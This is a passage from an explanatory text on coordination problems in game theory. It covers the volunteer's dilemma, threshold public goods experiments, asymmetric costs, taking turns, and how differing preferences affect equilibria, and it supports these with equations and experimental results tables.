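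Corazzini and colleagues also ran a version in which groups had enough tokens to fund all four projects. Each of the four members had 220 tokens, for a total of 880, and the projects needed 528. Groups funded at least one project in 77% of rounds but all four in only 24%. Members would have earned 824 points each if everyone had contributed a quarter of what each project needed, compared with 440 if everyone had kept all their tokens, so leaving projects unfunded was a coordination failure by the definition above. The researchers suggest that people may have been satisfied with funding a few projects because they risked losing the tokens they gave to any project.

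In this version, the members were in the same position as Bindewald's OOOO. Each project was worth funding with the others' help but not alone, since 132 tokens were worth 264 points to their owner and a funded project returned only 162. Equal weighting predicts that a group in this position achieves all four goals in one equilibrium out of 16, or about 6% of the time. The groups achieved all four 24% of the time over all 12 rounds, and 25% of the time in the first round, when they had no earlier success to repeat.

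### Letting one person choose

A group that can't agree on a goal can let one member choose. In *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019) offered groups of four a choice of 12 projects. Four projects had a bonus of 30 and the others 20, and the computer reshuffled which four had the higher bonus after every fourth round. In two of the three conditions, the computer also picked a random member as intermediary each round, and the others could send that person tokens before anyone gave to a project.

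| Condition | Rounds with a funded project | Tokens sent to the intermediary per round |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 39.4% | none |
| Intermediary who could keep the money | 29.6% | 48 |
| Intermediary who had to pass it on to projects | 66.2% | 85 |

Intermediaries helped only when a rule prevented them from keeping the money. Without the rule, donors gave less than they did with no intermediary. With the rule, intermediaries added an average of 25 tokens of their own to what they received.

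The rule helped most just after a reshuffle, when groups had no earlier success to repeat. Without an intermediary, no group funded a project in round 1 or round 5, and one group in 18 did so in round 9. With the rule, between half and two thirds of the groups succeeded in those rounds. The groups without an intermediary had caught up by the last round. Drawing the intermediary at random decided who would choose, much as Dana's cards decided which friend went where.

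A refund bonus reduces the risk of choosing the wrong project by paying donors extra if the project they supported misses its target. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019) reports that such bonuses substantially raise the success rate when donors can support several projects, and that the gains exceed the cost. Ansink, Koetse and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdfunding Conservation (and Other Public Goods)*, tested seed money and decoy projects on a website resembling a crowdfunding platform, but only some of their treatments affected coordination.

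### Whose goal the group drops

In those experiments, all members of a group valued the projects equally, so nobody minded which ones the group neglected. In *Coordinated selection of collective action* (2024), Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave each of the four members a different favourite project. A funded project paid a bonus of 39 points to the member who favoured it and 27 to each of the others. In some groups, the members also had different numbers of tokens, from 34 to 76.

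| Members | Rounds with a funded project |
|---|---|
| Identical | 50.0% |
| Different favourites | 34.4% |
| Different wealth | 53.9% |
| Different favourites and different wealth | 56.7% |

Groups found it harder to agree when members differed only in their favourite projects. When members also differed in wealth, they could agree on the richest member's favourite, which accounted for about 96% of the successes. In the first round, before the richest member had done anything, the other three members together gave that project an average of 42 tokens, compared with 8 to 23 for each of the other favourites. It was enough that people expected others to look to the richest member, so nobody had to lobby or give more.

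The richest member also contributed more. Over all rounds, they gave an average of 45 tokens to their own favourite, while the poorest gave it 17. Members whose favourites the group ignored were therefore partly compensated by contributing less.

Wealth no longer decides which project a group funds when most members want the same one. *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) studied groups with one "star", who had 76 tokens, and three other members with 48 each. The star's favourite project paid the star 39 points and the others 27 each. Projects favoured by the majority paid the star 21 and the others 33 each. Both kinds gave the group 120 bonus points in total, so choosing between them affected only how the points were divided. In some groups the majority had one favourite, and in others it had three equally good ones. The rest of the 12 projects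 paid everyone 20, and the last column of the table includes the few rounds in which a group funded one of these.

| Majority's favourites | Star gives | Funded the star's favourite | Funded a majority favourite | Funded any project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | at the same time | 0% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| One | first | 31.1% | 36.7% | 71.1% |
| One | last | 18.9% | 60.6% | 79.4% |
| Three | at the same time | 33.9% | 13.9% | 47.8% |
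| Three | first | 60.0% | 15.6% | 75.6% |
| Three | last | 37.8% | 25.0% | 62.8% |

When the majority had one favourite project, it usually got its way, and no group funded the star's project when everyone gave at the same time. When the majority had three favourites, it first had to agree on one, and only the star's project stood out. Groups then neglected what most of their members wanted, although three people with 48 tokens each could have paid for one of the majority's favourites without the star.

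The order of giving also mattered. A star who gave first showed the others which project to support, and this helped most when the majority had three favourites. A star who gave last could make up whatever was missing, which worked best when the majority already agreed.

### When neglect is right

A group should neglect a goal if it doesn't have the resources to achieve every goal and the others are worth more. The case for neglect is stronger when each goal needs a minimum amount of effort, because effort spread too thinly then achieves nothing. If the roof and the garden each need a day's work, two volunteers with half a day each can finish one job together, but they finish neither if they split up.

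If the group has time for every goal, one test is whether a goal is worth more to all the members together than the work it takes. In AAAA, the garden is worth a quarter of a day to each volunteer, or one day in total, and takes two days, so the group is right to leave it. In AAB, it is worth 1.75 days in total and takes 1.5, so neglecting it loses a quarter of a day of value. The B would work a whole day on it, but one of the As would have to add half a day for something worth only a quarter of a day to them. The two could agree to this if the B took on some of that A's other work.

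In AAAB, the garden is worth exactly the two days it takes, so the test favors neither choice. The B member still has a preference, because they gain a quarter of a day's worth of value from the repaired roof and lose 1.25 days' worth from the neglected garden. The test also adds up the members' days as if giving up a day were equally hard for everyone, which may be wrong if some have much less time than others.

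Groups that face the same choice repeatedly could share the losses by funding each member's favourite in turn. In the 2024 experiment, members with different favourites were labelled A to D, so they could have gone in alphabetical order and funded each favourite in three of the 12 rounds. Each member would then have received an average bonus of 30 points, whereas always funding the same project meant 39 for one member and 27 for the other three. Few groups seem to have considered changing projects. Of the 60 groups in the four conditions, 49 funded the same project every time they succeeded, nine never succeeded and two switched.

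## Who volunteers when one person is enough

The projects in the last section needed contributions from several people, but sometimes one person can do the whole job. Each person would rather do it than leave it undone, but would prefer that somebody else did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced a model of this situation in 1985 and called it the *volunteer's dilemma*.

Suppose the visitor lands late at night and messages Ana, Ben and Clara for a lift. One car is enough. Each friend gains 100 if the visitor is collected, and anyone who drives loses 50. If one friend drives, the driver gets 50 and the others get 100. If nobody drives, everyone gets 0. If two drive, each of them gets 50 and the second trip achieves nothing. The friends decide at the same time and cannot talk to each other.

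The friends need to take different roles, but only one of them has to drive, and everybody would rather stay at home. A friend who expects someone else to drive should stay at home, and one who expects nobody else to drive should go. The pure equilibria are the profiles with exactly one driver, so there is one for each player. All of them are strict, since the driver would lose 50 by staying at home and anyone else would lose 50 by driving too.

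### Why a larger group can be less reliable

If nothing distinguishes the friends, the only equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy is a mixed one. Let *U* be the benefit to each player, *K* the cost of volunteering, *N* the number of players and *q* the probability that a player stays at home. Volunteering pays *U* − *K* for certain. Staying at home pays *U* unless all the other players stay at home too, so it is worth *U*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹) on average. Players are willing to randomise only if these are equal, which means that

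*q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *K*/*U*.

The chance that nobody volunteers is *q*ᴺ, which equals (*K*/*U*) × *q*. The table gives the results when *K* is half of *U*.

| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

The group becomes less reliable as it grows. Ana is indifferent between driving and not driving only if the chance that nobody else will drive is one half, however many others there are. The group fails if nobody else drives and Ana doesn't either. She is less likely to drive in a larger group, so the chance of failure rises towards one half. Each player's expected payoff is *U* − *K*, which they could have had for certain by volunteering.

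Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the fall in each person's willingness to act as a group grows. Newspapers reported that almost 40 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and did nothing. Researchers later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the case prompted decades of research on bystanders.

Experiments usually support only half of the theory. People volunteer less in larger groups, but studies typically find no fall in the chance that somebody volunteers (Ginzburg 2025, *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*). In the largest test, *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decided once whether to volunteer. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost €5 or €8.

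| Group size | Cost €5: equilibrium | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: equilibrium | Cost €8: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none at the lower cost and 59% had none at the higher cost. The larger groups had more volunteers than they needed. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 when one would have been enough. The group's members still averaged €8.93 each, against €5 in the mixed equilibrium. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the individual volunteering rates are better evidence than the group results.

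### The player with the lower cost volunteers less

Now suppose that Clara is away. Driving costs Ana 20, because she lives near the airport, and costs Ben 80. The obvious solution is for Ana to go, and that is a strict equilibrium, but so is Ben going. There is also a mixed equilibrium, which Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, showed has an odd property.

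Ana is willing to randomise only if Ben stays at home with probability 0.2, because driving and staying at home then both give her 80. Ben is willing to randomise only if Ana stays at home with probability 0.8. So when both randomise, Ana drives 20% of the time and Ben drives 80% of the time, even though Ana loses less by driving than Ben does.

| | Chance of driving in the mixed equilibrium | Payoff in the mixed equilibrium | Payoff if Ana drives | Payoff if Ben drives |
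|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (cost 20) | 20% | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Ben (cost 80) | 80% | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Each player's probability depends on the other's cost, not their own. If Ana bought a faster car and her cost fell to 10, she would still drive 20% of the time, and Ben would have to drive 90% of the time to keep her indifferent.

The same reasoning works for any number of players. Let *r*ᵢ be player *i*'s cost divided by their benefit. Each player must face a probability of *r*ᵢ that all the others stay at home. Multiplying these *N* conditions together, each player's probability of staying at home appears *N* − 1 times, so the chance that everyone stays at home is

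*Q* = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/(*N* − 1)),

and player *i* stays at home with probability *Q*/*r*ᵢ. The smaller a player's cost, or the greater their benefit, the less they volunteer. Diekmann's illustration is a drowning person and three bystanders, only one of whom can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in.

The illustration works only if the swimmer's cost is not much lower than the others'. *Q*/*r*ᵢ is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019) gives the condition for an equilibrium in which everyone randomises. If the benefit is 100 and jumping in costs each of the two non-swimmers 80, the swimmer's cost has to be above 64. Below that, if the non-swimmers follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is the one where the swimmer goes in alone. With only two bystanders,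 the odd equilibrium in which everyone randomises exists however much their costs differ.

There is also good reason to expect Ana to drive even when the odd equilibrium exists. She should go unless she is at least 80% sure that Ben will, and Ben should stay at home unless he is at least 80% sure that Ana will stay at home. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go or stay, she goes and he stays. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection makes this idea precise as *risk dominance*. For each pure equilibrium, it multiplies what the two players would lose by deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one to aim at. Each would lose 80 when Ana drives and only 20 when Ben drives, so the products are 6,400 and 400, and the equilibrium in which Ana drives is risk dominant.

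### What people do when costs differ

Diekmann tested the two competing predictions with 328 students at the University of Mannheim. Each filled in a questionnaire about one version of the game, in which 100 points were worth 10 German marks. He left out 27 students who misunderstood the payoffs. The table shows how often the remaining students chose to volunteer in the two-person versions.

| Costs of the two players | Cheaper player: mixed equilibrium | Cheaper player: observed | Dearer player: mixed equilibrium | Dearer player: observed |
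|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 61% | 50% | 61% |
| 40 and 50 | 50% | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| 10 and 50 | 50% | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| 20 and 80 | 20% | 84% | 80% | 7% |

The students did nearly the opposite of the mixed equilibrium, most clearly when the costs were furthest apart. If Ana and Ben behaved like the students in the last row, the visitor would get a lift 85% of the time, hardly more than the 84% in the mixed equilibrium. But together they would spend about 22 on driving on average instead of 68, because the one with the lower cost would usually drive.

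The students made one decision each, and Diekmann never actually paired them up. In an experiment at Loyola Marymount University, Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, had 144 students play for 24 rounds with new partners each time. The benefit was $1, and in each round chance set a student's cost at 20 or 60 cents. They report that low-cost players volunteered 91.9% of the time and high-cost players 6.5%. These figures come from groups of different sizes, as the fuller table in Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, makes clear. The like-for-like comparison, when everyone knew the costs in their group, is:

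| Group | Low-cost players | High-cost players |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, one of each | 91.9% | 15.7% |
| Six players, three of each | 53.2% | 6.5% |

In the pairs, the two players would have volunteered 40% and 80% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. In the groups of six, three players had lower costs than the others, but cost didn't single out one of them, so those three faced an ordinary volunteer's dilemma among themselves. If the high-cost players stay out and the other three randomise, each of the three should volunteer 55% of the time, which is very close to the observed rate. At the observed rates, a group would have no volunteer about 8% of the time and more than one about 61% of the time.

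Groups can also overcome the diffusion of responsibility when one member can act at a lower cost than the rest. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which one player could steal 50 points from each of two or five others. If at least one victim paid to punish the thief, all the victims got their money back. Punishing cost 25 points, except in unequal groups, where it cost 25 for one "strong" player and 35 for the others. The computer formed new groups and assigned new roles every round.

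In the equal groups, the share of victims who punished fell from 47% with two victims to 24% with five. In the unequal groups, strong players punished 88% of the time with two victims and 73% with five, and the other victims hardly ever did. Unequal groups of both sizes got their money back more often than equal ones. The gap between the strong players' rates narrowed with practice, to 90% and 84% in the last five of the 15 rounds, and was no longer significant. The researchers looked at this trend only after seeing the main results, and suggest that people in larger groups need longer to notice that one of them has a lower cost.

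That might explain the one result in Diekmann's study that went the other way. In his groups of five, one player had a cost of 40 and four had a cost of 50. The player with the lower cost volunteered 30% of the time and the others 56%. These students decided only once, and the gap in costs was small.

Kawagoe and colleagues found another limit when they varied benefits as well as costs. They tested 15 pairs in each condition at Chuo University in Tokyo, with costs of 200 and 400 yen.

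| Benefit to the cheaper player | Benefit to the dearer player | Cheaper player volunteered | Dearer player volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 87% | 13% |
| 600 | 1,000 | 80% | 40% |
| 350 | 600 | 33% | 47% |

In all three conditions, the player with the lower cost also had the lower cost as a share of their benefit, so risk dominance predicts that this player volunteers. People's choices matched that prediction in the first two conditions but not in the third, where volunteering would have taken more than half of the low-cost player's benefit and left them with 150 yen while the other player got 600. In three-person groups with one low-cost player, that player volunteered 75% of the time when the benefits were equal and 33% when the other two gained more. In the model that best fit both these data and Diekmann's, players usually choose the better option but make more mistakes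 when the options are close in value.

### When costs are private

So far everyone has known everyone's costs. If the friends know only their own, the odd prediction disappears. Suppose each friend's cost is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100. The others can't base their choices on a cost they don't know, so each friend faces the same chance that somebody else will drive. The friends with low costs then have the most reason to go. In equilibrium, those with costs below a certain cutoff drive and those above it stay at home.

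A friend whose cost is exactly at the cutoff *t* is indifferent. If each of the others stays at home with probability (100 − *t*)/60, the condition is

*t*/100 = ((100 − *t*)/60)ᴺ⁻¹.

| Friends | Cutoff | Chance that nobody drives | Expected payoff above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 39% | 37.5 |
| 3 | 55.4 | 41% | 44.6 |
| 5 | 49.6 | 42% | 50.4 |
| 10 | 45.1 | 41% | 54.9 |

A group of five is slightly more likely than a pair to leave the visitor stranded, yet none of its members is worse off. Friends with costs below the larger group's cutoff drive in either case and get the same payoff. Friends with higher costs gain, because somebody else is more likely to go in their place. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, prove that this holds generally. The chance of success can fall as the group grows, but the average payoff always rises, and everyone's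 expected payoff approaches that of a person with the lowest possible cost.

People also volunteer more when they don't know each other's costs. When Healy and Pate hid the other players' costs, the average rate of volunteering rose from 37.5% to 46.5%, but the groups earned no more, because much of the extra volunteering duplicated someone else's. In a pair, the only equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule is to volunteer when their cost is 20 cents and not when it is 60. If the four combinations of costs are equally likely, both players volunteer a quarter of the time, and neither volunteers another quarter of the time.

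### Waiting for someone else

People can often see whether anyone has acted yet, and then the first to act bears the burden and spares the rest. In 1984, Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff analysed this as a waiting game in which players know how burdensome acting would be for themselves but not for the others. Delay harms everyone, so each player must decide how long to wait.

Suppose each friend loses 1 for every minute of delay. A friend who waits one more minute loses 1 but may see somebody else set off, which saves the whole cost of driving. Friends with higher driving costs save more this way, so they wait longer. The friend with the lowest cost goes first, nobody makes a wasted trip, and the visitor always gets a lift eventually, but the group loses time waiting.

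If the costs are known, the odd equilibrium returns when people can wait. Ana, whose cost is 20, is indifferent between leaving and waiting another minute if the chance that Ben leaves in that minute is 1 in 20. Ben, whose cost is 80, is indifferent if the chance that Ana leaves is 1 in 80. So in this equilibrium Ben is four times as likely as Ana to leave at any moment. He drives 80% of the time, and the average wait is 16 minutes. As before, there are also pure equilibria, including one in which Ana leaves at once.

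Some people don't want to wait, because they want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017, *Let Me, or Let George?*) designed an experiment to find them. In each round, everyone in a group of two to eight received $10 except one unlucky member. The others had 30 seconds to offer to give up $1 or $4. If anyone did, the unlucky member got $10 minus that amount, and only the first to volunteer paid. There was no penalty for waiting and nobody could see whether others had already volunteered, so anyone who preferred somebody else to pay had no reason to volunteer before the last moment.

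| Cost of helping | Helper's name announced? | Volunteered at the first moment | Refused even as the only possible helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | no | 22% | 21% |
| $1 | yes | 36% | 17% |
| $4 | no | 15% | 40% |
| $4 | yes | 19% | 42% |

Bergstrom and colleagues call people who volunteered at the first moment "let-me-do-it" types. Many of the others were "last-resort" types, who would help if nobody else did. The 12% to 19% who volunteered at intermediate times fitted neither description.

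The share of let-me-do-it types, who want to act whatever the others do, did not depend on group size, which helps explain why large groups in experiments nearly always have a volunteer. If 15% of people are this type, a group of 20 includes at least one of them 96% of the time. People who had joined a bone marrow registry, where a donor often knows that others could take their place, were 14 percentage points more likely to volunteer at once, but there were only 23 of them and the difference was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.059).

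These types are only approximate. When asked afterwards, between a third and a half of those who had waited until the last moment said they would prefer to be the one who paid. Some may have been trying to sound generous, since the question had no consequences.

### The same volunteer every time

When the same people meet repeatedly, a group can rely on one steady volunteer or take turns. *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021) reports two experiments. In the first, groups of three in Utrecht played 48 rounds. The benefit was 80 cents and volunteering cost 50, but in half the groups it cost one player only 30. The second varied what made one player stand out. In some groups it was only a pink box on the screen where the others had blue ones. The table gives the share of rounds in which a group followed each pattern,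 counting only runs of at least three rounds.

| Who stood out | That player always volunteered | All three took turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 34% |
| A cheaper player, always the same one | 30% | 7% |
| A cheaper player, drawn anew each round | 54% | 1% |
| A player with a pink box, always the same one | 0% | 42% |
| A player with a pink box, drawn anew each round | 18% | 25% |
| A dearer player, always the same one | 1% | 32% |
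| A dearer player, drawn anew each round | 2% | 27% |

Groups took turns volunteering, though they could have used the pink box to choose the same player every time. They relied on the player who stood out only when that player also had a lower cost of volunteering, which meant the group gained from the arrangement. Even then, they did so much more often when the lower-cost role moved between players.

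The payoffs show why. If the player with the lowest cost of volunteering always volunteers, that player earns 50 cents a round and the other two earn 80 each. If all three take turns, the low-cost player averages 70 cents and the others about 63. Having the low-cost player always volunteer raises the group's total from 197 to 210 cents a round, but that player earns 20 cents less than by taking turns. When the computer randomly picks a new low-cost player each round and that player volunteers, everyone averages 70 cents, so the group gets the higher total and shares it equally.

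Caring about others did not help groups take turns. In the first experiment, when volunteering cost every member the same, groups with more people who had shared generously in an earlier test took turns less often, apparently because several of these people kept volunteering at once. The second experiment did not clearly reproduce this result.

The regular volunteer also need not be the person who finds the task easiest. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace examine groups whose members occasionally revise their choices and sometimes make mistakes. They find that over the long run, a player who finds the task relatively burdensome may do it if that player is less likely to waver. For an airport pickup, a friend who lives an hour away but always turns up may be a better volunteer than one who lives nearby but sometimes forgets.

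Diekmann writes that strong players are "so to speak, exploited" by the weak, and the example of Ana and Ben makes this complaint precise. In the mixed equilibrium, Ana gets 80 on average and Ben gets 20. If Ana always drives, she still gets 80 but Ben gets 100. An agreement that the person with the lower cost should go therefore benefits only Ben. Ana has no reason to refuse, since she would get 0 if nobody went, but she could fairly ask for a share of the gain.

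Taking turns would give Ana 90 on average but leave Ben with 60, because he would have to make the expensive trip half the time. If Ana always drove and Ben paid her 10 each time, both would get 90. Thanks can also reward a volunteer. When helping cost $1 in Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment, the share who volunteered at once rose from 22% to 36% if helpers were announced afterward.

Someone who can volunteer at low cost has a reason to hide this if they get nothing in return. If Ana could convince Ben that driving would cost her 90, he would look like the natural driver. She would then get 100 instead of 80, but the trip would cost 80 instead of 20.

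## How different preferences must be

Ana's lower driving cost gives both friends a good reason to expect that she will go, but it doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which Ben goes. Differences in taste usually don't rule out other equilibria either, because most people's preferences are milder than those of the children in the pets example, who each cared so little about the other animals that they would never help with them.

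Suppose Ana and Ben each go to the station or the airport, as before, but now each has a favourite. Each gets 2 for being alone at their favourite place, 1 for being alone at the other, and 0 if both go to the same place.

### Opposite favourites

If Ana prefers the airport and Ben prefers the station, the payoffs are:

| | Ben: station | Ben: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: station | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
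| Ana: airport | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The better assignment stands out because it gives both players the most they can get. It is also safer to aim for, since Ana should go to the airport unless she is more than two-thirds sure that Ben will go there.

The reverse assignment is still a strict equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben misjudged each other's tastes the first time and each went to the place they like less. If each expects the other to return to the same place, switching alone would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. They can stay in the worse equilibrium even after they realise that both would prefer to swap.

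There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their favourite place only a third of the time. Ana is willing to randomise only if Ben goes to the airport two-thirds of the time, although he prefers the station. They are apart 5/9 of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3.

### When a preference is decisive

Suppose that sharing a favourite place is worth *s* instead of 0, while sharing the other place is still worth 0. Ana gets 1 if she is alone at the station and would get *s* by joining Ben at the airport. The worse equilibrium therefore survives when *s* is below 1 and vanishes when *s* is above 1.

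A preference is *mild* if the player would rather be alone at the other place than share the favourite, and *decisive* if the player would rather share. A player with a decisive preference goes to the favourite place whatever the other player does. The table shows the pure equilibria in each case.

| Preferences | Opposite favourites | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Both mild | Two: both at their favourites, or neither | Two: either player gets the favourite |
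| One decisive | One: both at their favourites | One: the decisive player gets the favourite |
| Both decisive | One: both at their favourites | One: they collide |

One decisive player is enough to remove the worse equilibrium, provided the other player knows about the preference. This helps even when both like the same place, because the player with the weaker preference gives way. Two decisive players with the same favourite always collide. If *s* is 1.2, they get 2.4 in total, but they could have had 3 by separating.

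Mild preferences don't change either player's best reply. If Ben is at the airport, Ana's best reply is still the station, as it was when she had no favourite. The pure equilibria are therefore the same as for identical players, and the preferences only make one of them more attractive. Decisive preferences change a best reply, but players who have them no longer put avoiding each other first, so the game doesn't fit the stricter definition of an anti-coordination game.

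### Crowds at two places

In a larger group, a player's preference for an action is stronger the more crowding they will accept to take it. Suppose ten friends each choose the station or the airport, and everyone dislikes company. If nobody prefers either place, they split five and five, which they can do in 252 ways.

Suppose instead that five of them prefer the airport and five prefer the station. If avoiding one extra person matters more to them than being at the place they prefer, all 252 equilibria remain, but only one puts everybody at their preferred place. If being at their preferred place matters more, only that equilibrium remains, because someone at the station who prefers the airport would move even if it made the group there six instead of five.

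*On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which each player switches when the share of others on an action passes a personal threshold. Some players are "stubborn", with thresholds so extreme that they never switch. If everyone wants to differ, a pure equilibrium always exists, however much their thresholds vary. If some players want to match, it may not exist. For example, in a game between one player who wants to match and one who wants to differ, one of them always wants to switch.

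In a network, a mild preference can leave many people on the action they dislike. Mazzoli and Sánchez (2017), in *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences*, simulated groups in which each player liked one of two actions. A player's payoff was the number of neighbours who chose the other action, plus one, and this sum was multiplied by α if the player took the liked action or β if the player took the disliked one, with α between β and 2β. Between two connected players, this rule allows only mild preferences. If α is 1.5 and β is 1, for example, a player gets 2 from the disliked action when they differ and 1.5 from the liked action when they match.

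Most simulations had 100 players, who repeatedly chose the best reply to their neighbours' last choices. When α was barely larger than β, about half the players ended up on each action, but their choices were unrelated to their tastes, so about half were on the action they disliked. When α was close to 2β, the share of players on each action followed the share who liked it, and fewer players were on the action they disliked. None of these simulations ended with everybody on the action they liked.

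The results got worse in some groups when players knew only how common each taste was and expected their neighbours to follow their tastes. If everyone liked the same action, each player expected the others to choose it and switched, so they all chose the action nobody liked. An even mix of tastes worked best, because players who expected their neighbours to split evenly between the two actions had no reason to give up the one they liked.

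### The same favourite

If Ana and Ben both prefer the airport, no assignment is best for both. When they split up, the one at the airport gets 2 and the one at the station gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to the airport two-thirds of the time, which makes the expected payoffs from the airport (2 × 1/3) and the station (1 × 2/3) equal. They end up apart 4/9 of the time, less often than if each had tossed a coin, and each expects 2/3. Either would do better by going to the station while the other went to the airport, which pays 1, but each would rather the other took the station.

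This is the same game as the *battle of the sexes*, in which a couple wants to go out together but one prefers football and the other ballet. It is a matching game, but it becomes an anti-coordination game if the actions are "insist" on one's own favourite and "yield" to the other's, because the couple goes out together only if one insists and the other yields. According to *Normative conflict and history dependence*, pairs who play such games only once fail to coordinate up to 60% of the time. In the mixed equilibrium with payoffs of 2 and 1, pairs fail 56% of the time.

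Pairs who play repeatedly can share the better role by taking turns. In *Compromise or Alternation*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this depends on the gap between the roles. They used a repeated battle of the sexes, in which players earned money only if they chose the same option, not different ones. Options A and B each favoured one player, and a compromise option, C, paid 100 to both. After a practice phase, 96 students at Tsinghua University each played 20 rounds with each of three partners in turn.

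| Payoffs on A or B | Matched on A or B | Matched on C | Matched in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 50 | 76% | 12% | 87% |
| 220 and 80 | 81% | 10% | 91% |
| 180 and 120 | 88% | 2% | 89% |

Pairs chose the compromise more often when the gap was wider. Alternating between A and B was the most common strategy at every gap, and players who alternated earned an average of 150 a round instead of 100. Pairs were most likely to alternate if both players had done so with earlier partners. When the gap was smallest, some pairs stayed with one player's favourite throughout, since the other player still got 120. Lv and colleagues contradict themselves on whether alternation was more common at the widest gap or the middle one, so the gap's effect on alternation is unclear.

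The compromise doesn't work in a game where players want to choose differently, because it has both of them choose the same third option. If Ana and Ben both went to the bus terminal to be fair, they would collide. They could still alternate, which would give each of them an average payoff of 1.5 a round.

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied players in conflict over different payoffs. They compared small and large payoff gaps, and simultaneous choices with choices that players could adjust as they watched each other. Indiana University's *Disagreeing to Agree*, a popular account of the work, uses the example of two former partners who both want the better coffee without having to meet. According to this account, early conflict is useful because competing for the better option often motivates a group to start taking turns.

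### Is natural variety enough?

Groups don't usually pick members for having different favourites. If Ana and Ben are each equally likely to prefer either place, and neither knows the other's taste, there is an equilibrium in which both go to their favourites. Ana expects 2 × 1/2 = 1 at her favourite place and 1/2 at the other. They end up apart half the time, as they would by tossing coins, because neither can predict the other's taste. But each expects 1 instead of the 0.75 they would expect from tossing coins, because whenever they separate, both are at their favourite place.

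Knowing each other's tastes helps the players more. If their favourites differ, both can get 2, and if they share a favourite, each still gets 2/3 on average in the mixed equilibrium. Across both cases, each player averages 4/3, and they choose different actions 72% of the time.

By the same reasoning, varied preferences do little to help larger groups take different actions. If *n* players have independent favourites, each equally likely to be any of *n* actions, the probability that all their favourites differ is *n*!/*n*ⁿ, the same as if they chose at random. The probability is lower if some actions are more popular than others. Players who choose at random can also try again after a collision, but players whose favourites clash will probably have the same favourites next time.

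Larger groups do better if the number of goals stays the same and several people can support one goal. With four goals and *N* people, the chance that every goal is somebody's favourite is

1 − 4(3/4)ᴺ + 6(1/2)ᴺ − 4(1/4)ᴺ.

The table compares this with a case in which 40% of people favour one goal, 30% another, 20% a third and 10% the last.

| People | Four equally popular goals | Popularity of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% |
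|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 6% |
| 10 | 78% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 87% |
| 40 | over 99% | 99% |

In practice, people's favourites do seem to cluster. The World Economic Forum's *Ending hunger and poverty are the top priorities for global public* (2021) reports an Ipsos poll on the United Nations' development goals. Ending hunger and poverty ranked highest overall, and health, in third place, was among the top three in 16 countries. National rankings hide differences between individuals, but they suggest that the less popular goals would often have no supporters in a small group.

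In a bigger group, the popular goals also have more supporters than they need. With ten people and four equally popular goals, on average fewer than one goal is the favourite of exactly one person. When several people favour the same goal, they have to settle who does the work, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

### Unique priorities and shared favourites

Bindewald (2017), in *A survey suggests individual priorities are virtually unique*, asked people to divide resources among economic growth, poverty reduction, health and environmental protection. Their answers varied widely, and he argues this is evidence for individual purpose games like the one with the children and their pets.

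He found that a Dirichlet distribution could describe the answers. This is a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares, with one parameter for each goal. The relative sizes of the parameters determine the average shares, and their total determines how closely the answers cluster around those averages. If all the parameters equal 1, every division is equally likely.

Under a distribution like this, two people almost never give exactly the same answer, even if they agree on what matters most. One person might divide 100 points among four goals as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and another as 41, 29, 20 and 10. Their priorities differ, but they have the same favourite. There are 176,851 ways to divide the points in whole numbers. If all were equally likely, 100 people would all give different answers 97% of the time, but at least 25 would share a favourite because there are only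 four goals. Identical answers are more likely if people use multiples of ten, which allow only 286 answers. Among 20 people, there is then about an even chance that two give the same answer.

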